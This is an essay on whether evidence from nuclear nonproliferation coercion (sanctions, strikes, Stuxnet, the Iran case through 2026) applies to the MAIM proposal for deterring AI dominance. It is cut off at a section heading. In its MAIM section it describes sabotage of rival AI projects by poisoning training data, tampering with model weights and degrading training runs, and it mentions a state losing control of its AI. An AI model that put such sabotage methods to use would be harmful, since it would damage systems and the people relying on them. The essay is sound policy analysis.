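# Does evidence from nuclear-era coercion apply to rivalry over AI development?

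## What it would mean for nuclear evidence to apply to AI

Some strategists propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through artificial intelligence (AI). They hope that such threats will hold back a dangerous race and eventually lead to negotiated limits. If the United States threatened a Chinese AI project, or China an American one, would a negotiated limit become more or less likely? Most of the evidence on such threats comes from sanctions, ultimatums and strikes against states that tried to build nuclear weapons, and from the arms control treaties of the Cold War. Anyone applying that evidence to AI needs to know exactly what is being claimed about AI, and in which respects an AI rivalry would have to resemble the nuclear cases for their lessons to hold.

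### Coercion and its parts

Coercion is the use of threats or limited harm to change what another actor does. A state that threatens to destroy a rival's reactor unless work there stops is coercing, because the rival still has a choice. Destroying the reactor simply to be rid of it is brute force. During the 1970s and 1980s, for instance, South Africa came under international pressure to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, but it secretly built a nuclear arsenal anyway. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) attributes the failure of this pressure to South African leaders' belief that sanctions over apartheid would continue whatever they did about the bomb.

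Deterrence is the use of a threat to stop an actor from starting something. Compellence, a term coined by the economist Thomas Schelling, is the use of a threat to make an actor stop or reverse something already under way. Schelling uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example of both in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. The United States first tried deterrence by warning against the installation of weapons in Cuba, but the warning failed. Once the Soviet missiles were on the island, President Kennedy had to compel their removal, and he sent the fleet to sea to enforce a blockade.

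Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A state can deter by setting a limit and waiting, but to compel, it generally has to make the first move. It also has to set a deadline that leaves the target time to comply, explain how much compliance is enough, and choose pressure that it can stop afterwards.

Both kinds of threat depend on assurance, a credible promise that the threatened harm will not follow if the target complies. Without it, the target expects to suffer either way and has no reason to give in. Libya is the standard nuclear example. Muammar Qaddafi suspected that the United States and Britain would disarm him and then attack anyway. According to Pauly, the two governments put much of their effort into easing this fear. They kept potential spoilers out of the talks, and they showed Libya how much they already knew about its purchases on the nuclear black market, so that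 Qaddafi would not worry about giving himself away by confessing. He gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later American and British airpower helped to topple him.

Pauly calls the underlying difficulty the assurance dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make its threat more believable also make its promise of restraint less believable.

### The MAIM proposal

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) applied this way of thinking to AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper describes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could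 answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own.

States would threaten a rival's bid for what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly". A state would have one if its AI gave it complete dominance over its rivals, for example by finding every submarine and mobile launcher on which their nuclear deterrents depend. The most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and each generation designs the next. Even a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year. Rivals would have reason for alarm because the leading state might either dominate them or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone.

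The threatened harm escalates in steps, starting with espionage. The second step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or bribed insiders corrupt training data, tamper with a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or degrade a training run so that the finished system performs poorly. The third is open cyberattacks on data centres, their cooling systems or the power plants that feed them. The fourth is physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably unnecessary. The last is wider hostilities and threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to make these steps common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.

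Restraint would then arrive in stages. First, any state considering a bid for monopoly holds back because it expects rivals to disable its project. The paper maintains that this situation already exists by default and needs no lengthy treaty negotiations. Second, the threat gives states leverage to demand inspections. A state that wants to build more capable AI has a reason to accept them, because openness lowers the risk that a nervous rival will attack a harmless facility. The paper suggests that AI systems might carry out some inspections and report only whether a site complies. Third, the standoff ends. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want it to last for decades, and they picture a détente in which the powers jointly supervise a slow intelligence recursion and negotiate how to share its benefits.

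The paper works out the first stage in far more detail than the last, which takes up only a few sentences of its conclusion. In those sentences, détente comes from prosperity rather than from the threat of sabotage, because leaders whose countries have grown rich on AI would see more to gain from economic interdependence. So the paper explains how threats could produce a standoff and an incentive to accept inspections, but explains much less about how a standoff becomes an agreement.

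It is also somewhat unclear whether MAIM is deterrence or compellence. Hendrycks and colleagues call it deterrence, and a threat against starting an intelligence recursion would be deterrence if nobody had started one. But they also write that several companies already have projects whose eventual goal is superintelligence. A threat to sabotage those projects unless they halt would be closer to compellence, as Schelling observed of all threats against an activity that the opponent has already begun. To that extent, the record of attempts to stop nuclear programmes midway is at least as relevant as the record of MAD.

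### Four links in a chain

The claim that threats against AI projects lead to negotiated limits combines four claims that evidence could support or undermine separately:

1. The target notices the threat and believes it.
2. The target slows or stops its project.
3. The target agrees to talk about limits.
4. The parties can verify the resulting agreement, and it lasts.

In some nuclear cases, one link held and the next did not. In 2003 Iran scaled back its work on a nuclear weapon, which Pauly attributes to highly believable military threats after the American invasion of Iraq. But the programme moved underground and into activities that Iran could more easily deny. Iran had believed the threat and slowed down, without agreeing to a lasting limit. In 2015 it accepted limits and tighter inspections in a deal with the United States and five other powers, but the United States later withdrew.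 In Iraq, a different link failed. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its programmes for weapons of mass destruction and admitted inspectors, but it never gave a full account of what it had done. Saddam Hussein came to believe that sanctions would continue with or without inspectors, and he stopped cooperating.

A finding about one link is therefore not a finding about the next, but researchers often obscure this by reporting a single rate of "success". Pauly, for theoretical purposes, counts a partial concession as successful coercion because the target changed its behaviour, so Iran's retreat in 2003 counts as a success. The rule is reasonable for that purpose, but a success rate built on it measures roughly the second link, and a reader interested in treaties could easily mistake it for a measure of the fourth.

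Suppose each of the four links had a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held. The chance that all four would hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or only about 24 percent. The 70 percent figure is invented, and real links might be much stronger or weaker. If Pauly is right about the assurance dilemma, a more frightening threat could also strengthen the first link while weakening the third.

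The practical question is how much a threat changes the chance of a limit. Rivals sometimes negotiate without threatening each other's projects, so even a good estimate for the whole chain would need to be compared with the chance of a limit without the threat.

### External validity

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds for cases, actors, measures or times other than those studied. The cases studied are the source cases, and the case to which someone wants to apply the finding is the target case. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, a review of the methods literature, separate two problems that often go by the same name. Generalizability concerns whether conclusions from a sample hold for the larger population it came from, as in polling, while transportability concerns whether they hold for a different population. Applying nuclear findings to AI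 is a problem of transportability, because AI projects are not part of the population of nuclear programmes. Findley and colleagues consider transportability generally the harder problem.

They break it down by asking how the source and the target differ in units, treatments, outcomes, settings and time. Units are the actors, and treatments are what someone does to them, here the threat or the sabotage. Outcomes are the results that researchers measure, settings are the surroundings, and time is when it happens. The table compares the nuclear cases with an AI rivalry of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Several of its entries on AI come from *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI.

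| Dimension | Nuclear source cases | AI target case |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Governments with weapons programmes, such as South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran; in Cold War arms control, the two superpowers | The United States and China, together with the private firms that dominate AI development |
| Treatments | Sanctions and threats of force, with occasional sabotage or strikes | Espionage, sabotage of training runs, cyberattacks on data centres and, at the extreme, missiles |
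| Outcomes | Whether the state built a weapon, cut back its programme or accepted inspections | Whether the state gave up a bid for dominance or accepted joint supervision |
| Settings | Physical material that inspectors can measure, an established treaty and a widely shared fear of the bomb | Software that inspectors find hard to monitor, chips with many civilian uses and disagreement about the danger |
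| Time | Programmes and negotiations that ran for years or decades | Rapid development that could become much faster |

No single row rules out transfer. A difference matters only if it changes how the threat works, so Findley and colleagues add a sixth dimension, mechanisms, the causal process that connects treatment to outcome. MAD and MAIM also differ in mechanism. Under MAD a state holds back because it would suffer terrible retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM it holds back largely because its project would never be completed. A lesson about the fear of retaliation may therefore not apply to a state weighing the odds that saboteurs will succeed.

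The dimensions also interact. Findley and colleagues give the example of a survey experiment on foreign aid and social trust, whose results might hold in a later year or with a different measure of trust, yet fail if both changed. Moving from nuclear programmes to AI changes every dimension in the table at once.

The gap in time is a particular reason to doubt that nuclear evidence applies to AI. Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that findings about fast-changing subjects lose their value quickly, because the conditions that researchers assumed without stating no longer hold. Nuclear findings have lost value slowly, since a centrifuge in 2015 still enriched uranium for the same purposes as one in 1985. Even if someone had findings about AI projects, they might not stay accurate for long. Findley and colleagues also point out that nobody can check an inference about the future when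 making it.

How similar the two cases must be depends on what one wants from the evidence. They must be very similar for the size of an effect to carry over, such as the number of years by which sabotage delays a programme. They can be less similar if only the direction of the effect has to carry over, and knowing the direction would largely answer whether threats make limits more or less likely. Hatz describes uses of the nuclear analogy that require even less similarity. People can draw on it for concepts such as deterrence, for warnings about approaches that failed, and to make bold proposals respectable enough to discuss. These uses are aids to thinking, whereas someone who predicts that threats will bring about an AI agreement because they brought about nuclear ones is relying on a similarity between the cases and has to say what it is.

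### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone uses to estimate what will happen in a new one. An insurer might estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of drivers of the same age, or of drivers with the same model of car. Both choices are sensible, and they can give different estimates.

Success rates for coercion depend on which cases are counted and how. Pauly reports that American threats of all kinds have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the method of counting, and that stronger states in general have achieved their compellent aims in 36 percent of cases. These broad classes cover many subjects besides nuclear weapons. A narrower class would contain only threats of sanctions or force to enforce nonproliferation, of which Pauly counts at least 21. Its subject, a state's pursuit of a powerful technology, is closer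 to the AI case, but 21 cases are too few for much statistical analysis, and the great powers were mostly making these threats rather than receiving them.

Hendrycks and colleagues draw on several classes of evidence, each relevant to a different link in their argument. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment equipment, is evidence about whether covert sabotage can disrupt a project. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences, is evidence that peer rivals can agree to stay vulnerable, though sabotage of either side's missile programme did not bring it about. They also mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. This is perhaps the closest case to the situation described in MAIM, because one large power was considering sabotage of another's decisive technology.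 The United States did not go through with it, so the case is evidence about whether a state would carry out such a threat, but it provides very little evidence about how the target would respond.

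## What sanctions, threats and strikes did to nuclear programmes

Governments trying to stop another state's nuclear programme have relied mostly on economic sanctions. They have threatened force less often, and have only occasionally bombed or sabotaged a facility. Researchers have studied these methods separately, with different samples and definitions of success, so nobody can simply average their results. The best-supported finding is that, since the late 1970s, the prospect of American sanctions appears to have discouraged states that depended on the United States from starting weapons programmes, but sanctions have rarely stopped a programme that was already running.

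### Sanctions and the states that never started

Most of the evidence on nuclear sanctions comes from Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. His paper *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) combines a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions over proliferation, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He expanded it into a book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), which Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) debate in *Roundtable XI-9*. By the book's count, sanctions against programmes that had already started succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases, or about 14 percent. The failures include sanctions against South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and against North Korea since 2002.

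Miller argues that this low rate hides a much larger success. The reason is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we observe are not a fair sample. It works as follows:

1. A leader who is considering a nuclear weapons programme estimates how likely sanctions are and how much they would hurt.
2. If the threat is credible and the country depends heavily on the United States, the leader decides against the programme. The United States has nothing to punish, so no sanctions appear in the record.
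3. If the country has little to lose, or the leader wants the bomb badly enough, the programme goes ahead. The leader has already accepted sanctions as part of the price.
4. The United States imposes sanctions on these determined states, and the sanctions usually fail.
5. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions sees the failures and misses the states that never started.

Suppose ten states want a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters seven of them. The United States sanctions the other three, and one gives in. Imposed sanctions would have worked in only one case out of three, even though the policy as a whole stopped eight states out of ten. The real numbers are hard to find because nobody can directly observe what a state would have done without the threat.

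Miller gets around this by comparing the periods before and after a change in American policy. Before the mid-1970s the United States did not consistently punish proliferators. Then Congress passed laws, beginning with the Symington Amendment of 1976, that required cuts in aid to countries trading in the most sensitive nuclear technology. If the threat of sanctions deters, countries that depend on the United States should have become less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after those laws, and Miller finds this pattern. He measures dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. According to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of him, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

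By this argument, sanctions sometimes do stop a running programme because its leader has miscalculated, either by assuming that the United States would not impose them or by underestimating the harm they would do. South Korea and Taiwan both began their programmes before the laws of the 1970s made punishment likely. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and Nuclear Proliferation*, Miller (2014) concludes that a credible threat can halt a programme when the state depends on the United States and has underestimated the risk.

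South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops from the peninsula. He arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials threatened to withhold financing for South Korea's civilian reactors and to reconsider the wider relationship, including the alliance that protected the country from North Korea. Park cancelled the purchase in early 1976. South Korea had ratified the NPT the year before, so nobody needed to negotiate limits and inspections from scratch.

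Taiwan began work on nuclear weapons after China's first nuclear test in 1964 and promised to stop in the 1970s, when the United States threatened to end nuclear cooperation. It later resumed some of the work in secret. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) defected to the United States, which used its knowledge of the programme to make Taiwan shut down its research reactor. Even with enormous influence over Taiwan and a source inside the programme, the United States needed more than a decade to stop it.

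How much sanctions contributed to the decline in new programmes is less certain. The reviewers in the roundtable broadly accept that the threat of sanctions mattered, but Julia Macdonald points out that other things changed at about the same time. In the mid-1970s the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, started to restrict sales of nuclear technology, which made a bomb harder to build whether or not a leader feared sanctions. Matthew Fuhrmann raises a similar worry about the NPT, which came into force in 1970, though he notes that Miller's result holds when the statistical model accounts for membership. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He thinks the superpowers colluded to stop the spread of the bomb because each expected the other to arm its own friends otherwise. If he is right, American threats worked partly because states could not turn to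 the Soviet Union for help.

Miller's findings are therefore good evidence that a target can notice a threat, believe it and hold back, but weaker evidence about whether threats lead to talks. A state that quietly decides not to start a programme has nothing to negotiate over, and in most of these cases there was already a treaty it could join.

### Concessions before sanctions begin

If Miller's reasoning is right, other kinds of sanctions should also win more concessions when threatened than when imposed. Older research could not test this because it covered almost only imposed sanctions. In the best-known dataset, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott judged 34 percent of sanctions between 1914 and 1990 successful. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined their 40 successes and accepted only five, which lowered the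 success rate to about 5 percent. He argued that military force had settled 18 of the others.

Pape's objection matters for nuclear cases, where sanctions and military threats are often used together. But his list, like the one he criticised, leaves out most cases that ended with a threat, before any sanctions were imposed. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) reports that only 5 of the 116 cases in the dataset Pape criticised ended that way, including the American threat to South Korea in 1975. Governments have good reasons to keep such episodes secret, since the target does not want to look weak and the country making the threat may not want to embarrass an ally.

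Drezner looked instead at American disputes over trade, labour and the environment, where the law often requires officials to announce a threat. In 69 percent of the 195 cases he found, the United States never imposed the sanctions. He counted a success only if the target changed its policy and carried out the change.

| Subject of the dispute | Ended at the threat | Successful | Sanctions imposed | Successful |
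|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 cases | 56% | 15 cases | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 cases | 58% | 7 cases | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 38 cases | 92% | 38 cases | 53% |
| All three | 135 cases | 67% | 60 cases | 42% |

The difference for trade barriers is narrowly short of statistical significance even at a lenient threshold, but the overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A fair objection is that governments care much less about a fishing rule than about a nuclear deterrent. Drezner replies that higher stakes should lower the success rates of both threats and imposed sanctions, but that most successes should still come at the threat stage. That would preserve the direction of the finding, but it is no reason to expect two-thirds of threats against a nuclear programme, or any other prized military project, to succeed.

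*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a larger dataset, TIES, which also covers security disputes. It contains 1,412 cases from around the world. Countries imposed sanctions in 845 of them and only threatened sanctions in the other 567. If negotiated settlements count as successes, 262 cases succeeded at the threat stage (about 46 percent) and 314 succeeded after sanctions began (about 37 percent). Threats succeeded more often than imposed sanctions, as in Drezner's data, but by a much smaller margin. Nearly half of the TIES cases are trade disputes.

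The TIES dataset also shows how much the success rate depends on the definition of success. Sanctions and threats of sanctions worked 27 percent of the time if only a full or partial concession by the target counts as success and cases with unknown outcomes count as failures. The rate rises to 56 percent if settlements also count and the unknown cases are left out.

The pattern may also have a different cause from the one Miller and Drezner propose. Morgan and Kobayashi, who helped build the TIES dataset, later used it in *Talking to the Hand* (2021) to test the bargaining theory behind the selection effect. They reasoned that if governments anticipate each other's moves, threats should work better when the issue matters a great deal to the sender, and when sanctions would cost the sender little, because the target then has more reason to believe the threat. They found no support for these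 or several related predictions. Threats still succeed fairly often, but governments seem to take much less notice of each other than the theory assumes. Morgan and Kobayashi suggest that future work look at legal enforcement and at how individual businesses adjust.

This does not refute Miller. A leader can decide against a nuclear programme because a well-known law would cut off aid, without carefully judging American resolve. But it is a reason to be cautious about any plan that relies on a rival reading signals closely.

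### Military threats

Todd Sechser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, assembled the standard dataset on military compellence. His *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) contains 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened force if it refused. Sechser counts a threat as successful only if the target met all the demands and the challenger did not have to fight for them. The demands range from territory to changes of government, and very few concern nuclear programmes.

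One reason such threats fail is that the coercer does not know how determined its opponent is. Sechser explains in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that if the coercer did know, it could demand exactly as much as the opponent was willing to give up. Because it has to guess, it may demand too much.

Using the same dataset, Sechser and Fuhrmann found in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) that states with nuclear weapons were no more likely than others to succeed at compellence, even after allowing for selection effects. They argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to compellence because a state cannot use them to seize what it wants, and using them as a punishment would damage its own interests so badly that the target doubts the threat.

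By contrast, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that in crises between nuclear-armed states, those with the larger arsenal achieved their basic goals in 54 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent for those with the smaller one. He studied 20 crises, which gave him 52 observations because he counted each state in a pair separately. Kroenig argues that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run greater risks, so its opponent tends to back down first.

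The two results conflict less than they seem to. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that do not, whereas Kroenig compares nuclear states with larger and smaller arsenals. Sechser and Fuhrmann look only at whether a target gave in to a demand, but Kroenig can count a state as a winner for keeping what it already had, so his figures mix deterrence with compellence. Kroenig also has less independent evidence than his sample size suggests, because several observations often come from a single crisis.

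Sechser and Fuhrmann's measure is more relevant to stopping a programme that is already running. Their result suggests that the ability to do great damage is not enough to make a demand effective, because the target also considers whether the coercer would carry out the threat. Neither their study nor Kroenig's measures whether a concession led to a verified agreement, and Kroenig's crises involve threats between nuclear-armed rivals, who differ in important ways from the client states in Miller's successful cases.

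### Strikes and sabotage

An attack can delay a programme whether or not the target gives in, so it may produce the second link in the chain, a slower project, without coercion. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined attacks on nuclear facilities, from Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War to Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007. They found that attacks had sometimes delayed programmes, though not reliably, and that an attacker also has to consider how the target will respond.

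Strategists argue most about Israel's June 1981 attack on Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor. Supporters of preventive strikes often cite it as a success, because Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor and Iraq never built a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, used Iraqi sources and interviews to study the programme in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She concludes that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb, without a firm decision or an organised weapons programme. The reactor was also poorly suited to making weapons in secret, because French technicians and international inspectors were present.

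After the attack, Saddam Hussein set up a secret weapons programme and gave it far more money and staff. It had to use uranium enrichment, which was slower and more difficult than the reactor route might have been, but harder for outsiders to detect. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. In Braut-Hegghammer's account, the strike delayed Iraq's technical progress but made it more determined to have a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections afterwards ended the programme. The bombing destroyed only part of it, because American planners did not know about most of the nuclear sites. Inspectors found and dismantled much of the rest.

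The Syrian case turned out differently. Syria denied that the destroyed building had been a reactor, cleared the site and, as far as anyone has shown, did not try to build another. It had relied on North Korean help for a plant it could not easily replace, and civil war broke out a few years later. Iraq in 1981 could draw on trained scientists and growing oil wealth. With so few peacetime strikes to compare, it is hard to know which of these differences mattered.

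Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It infected the plant's industrial controllers and made the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, probably because of the worm. But it replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium continued to grow.

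Neither the United States nor Israel claimed responsibility for Stuxnet or attached a demand to it. Iran could not have stopped the damage by complying, so Stuxnet was brute force rather than coercion. Secrecy helped the sabotage work, but it also meant Stuxnet did little to bring about talks. To use sabotage as leverage, a state has to let the target know who is responsible and what would end the attacks, and the target can then look for the breach and close it.

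### Iran from 2006 to 2026

Iran has faced nearly every form of pressure used in the other cases. The United Nations (UN) Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, after Iran refused to suspend uranium enrichment. The programme grew anyway, from a test line of 164 centrifuges that year to about 19,000 installed in 2013. The pressure increased greatly in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States began penalising foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Iranian oil exports fell by roughly half.

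Serious bargaining began in 2013. Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek relief from sanctions. The United States, which had previously demanded that Iran have no enrichment programme, let Iran know that it could accept a small one. Iran, the United States and five other powers reached an interim agreement that November and a full one, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in July 2015. Iran reduced its stockpile of enriched uranium by 98 percent and shut down two-thirds of its centrifuges (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, *Getting the Balance Right*, 2021).

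Millar and colleagues credit multilateral diplomacy backed by European and UN sanctions. This fits Miller's account, in which Iran had prepared for American sanctions and then faced much broader ones. It also fits the finding by Morgan and colleagues that 51 percent of multilateral sanctions in the TIES dataset succeeded, against 31 percent of those imposed by one country. But the American concession on enrichment came so soon after the heaviest sanctions that it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Probably the sanctions gave Iran a reason to negotiate and the concession gave it something it could accept.

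President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them step by step. In April 2021, an explosion cut power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and, days later, started enriching uranium to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The programme expanded after sanctions and sabotage, as it had in the years up to 2012.

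In the spring of 2025 the United States and Iran held five rounds of talks while Trump threatened to use force if they failed. Negotiators had planned a sixth round for 15 June, but on 13 June Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined on 22 June. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating. No earlier sabotage had disabled so much of Iran's enrichment capacity.

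Since the strikes, however, Iran has not allowed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, to visit any of the bombed facilities. The agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began. That quantity could supply about ten weapons if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish how much remains or where it is.

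An attack can interrupt the inspections that a limit would depend on. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing made the visit impossible. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

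A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks hit nuclear facilities again (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum setting out broad principles for ending the war (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back (AFP, *Iran agreed to invite IAEA inspectors back into country*, 2026), but two days later Iran said it would admit them to the enrichment sites only after a final deal (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026).

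The disagreement was about inspections as well as timing. In *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, former officials stressed to Furlong that inspections would depend on how many places inspectors could enter and how freely. Inspectors would also have to reconstruct what had happened to the uranium during the long gap.

Inspectors were still waiting for access in the autumn. In October the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that Iran had a legal obligation to let them in, Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports. In November he told the agency's board that its only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran cited security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear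 information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

So far, the strikes have done much more for the second link than for the fourth. They disabled Iran's known enrichment plants, and a memorandum followed, but only after another war. Verification is worse than it was before June 2025, when inspectors were still visiting the enrichment sites and measuring the stockpile. It is also unclear whether Iran is now further from a bomb, because that depends on uranium, and perhaps equipment, that no outsider can locate. Without the strikes, Iran might have built a weapon by now, or the talks planned for 15 June might have produced a limit.

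### When compliance brings no relief

Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is an example of Pauly's assurance dilemma. After two bombing campaigns, Iran has reason to fear that cooperation will help with the next attack, because inspectors report where equipment and material are. An attacker could use that information to choose targets, whatever the inspectors intend.

Libya is the most encouraging case for those who think governments can overcome this problem. The UN had imposed sanctions in 1992 because Libya would not hand over suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and it suspended the sanctions in 1999 once Libya did. Qaddafi therefore had some evidence that concessions brought relief. In March 2003 his government approached Britain about its weapons programmes, and that October American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts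 to Libya. Qaddafi announced in December that he was giving up the programmes. The following year the United States removed nuclear equipment from Libya and lifted most of its economic sanctions on the country.

People have credited Libya's disarmament to the invasion of Iraq, to years of sanctions and to the private assurances that Pauly emphasises. All three were present, so we cannot tell from this case which was decisive. The programme was also in poor shape, with much of the equipment still packed, so Qaddafi gave up less than a state close to a bomb would have. Still, each step of the coercion worked for a time. Qaddafi believed the threat, halted the programme, negotiated and disarmed in a way that outsiders could check.

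Qaddafi's overthrow in 2011 makes Libya's example harder to repeat. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, a 2019 commentary for the think tank CNAS, lists Libya among four states that the United States punished after they had restrained their nuclear programmes. The others include Iran and Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003.

The fourth is North Korea, which also shows how a threat can lead to a limit. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT, and the Clinton administration threatened to seek UN sanctions. Former president Jimmy Carter intervened, and the two sides negotiated the Agreed Framework of 1994. North Korea froze plutonium production and readmitted inspectors. In return, the United States and its allies promised fuel oil, two reactors less suited to making weapons, and steps towards diplomatic recognition.

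North Korea's nuclear freeze lasted eight years. Millar and colleagues blame both sides for its collapse. The United States fell behind on its deliveries, partly because of opposition in Congress, while North Korea secretly pursued uranium enrichment. After the agreement broke down, North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in 2006, tested its first nuclear weapon. Heavy UN sanctions since then have not persuaded it to give up its arsenal.

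Miller's commentary adds an important condition to his earlier findings. The problem in the 1970s was that states doubted American threats, but he thought that by 2019 they had more reason to doubt American promises. If so, the deterrent effect he measured up to 2000 could weaken even though the penalties have become more severe. The events of 2025 and 2026 add to this concern, though it will take years to see whether more states start weapons programmes.

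### Agreements and conflicts in the findings

Research on sanctions and the history of strikes both suggest that pressure works best before a government has committed itself to a programme. Governments that have committed themselves have already accepted the consequences, and an attack may make them more determined. The exceptions, South Korea and Taiwan, depended on the United States for their survival, and no one had that kind of leverage over Saddam Hussein or Kim Jong-un.

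Scholars agree less on whether rewards work. Miller argues that inducements are less effective than sanctions. In the roundtable led by Saunders and colleagues, Coe disagrees, pointing out that France and Pakistan expected American help whether or not they gave up their programmes, so they had no reason to change course. An inducement has to depend on compliance, just as a punishment does. On this view, the failures that Miller cites were badly designed offers, and the effect of well-designed ones is still unknown. Rewards and punishments are also hard to separate, even in scholars' summaries of the record. Bell et al. (2023), for example, write of the United States "coercing or persuading" allies such as West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to abandon their programmes.

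People disagree about strikes mainly because they judge them by different measures. Those who look at how long an attack delayed the programme will be more impressed by Osirak or the 2025 campaign than those who look at what the target wanted afterwards, or what inspectors could still see. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence on Iraq is persuasive about motives, but it comes from one country, and the Syrian case is a reason not to generalise from it.

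The large datasets are little help in testing whether threats lead to negotiated limits, because they generally record nothing after the target's concession. The evidence on that question comes from a few cases, chiefly North Korea in 1994, Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2015. In all three, the coercing side offered something substantial in return for the limit. It offered North Korea fuel and reactors, Libya an end to isolation, and Iran permission to keep enriching uranium. The North Korean and Iranian agreements broke down within about a decade, and the Libyan government, which honoured its agreement, was overthrown.

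## Three views on whether the evidence applies

Strategists disagree about what this record means for AI. Some expect states to threaten a rival's AI project for much the same reasons they have threatened nuclear programmes. Others believe that AI differs from nuclear technology in the respects that made deterrence and arms control workable. A third group takes concepts and warnings from nuclear history but does not use it to predict how well a threat would work. These camps overlap. For example, two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, were among the first critics of MAIM and later drew on the Cold War for their own strategies.

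### The strategic logic carries over

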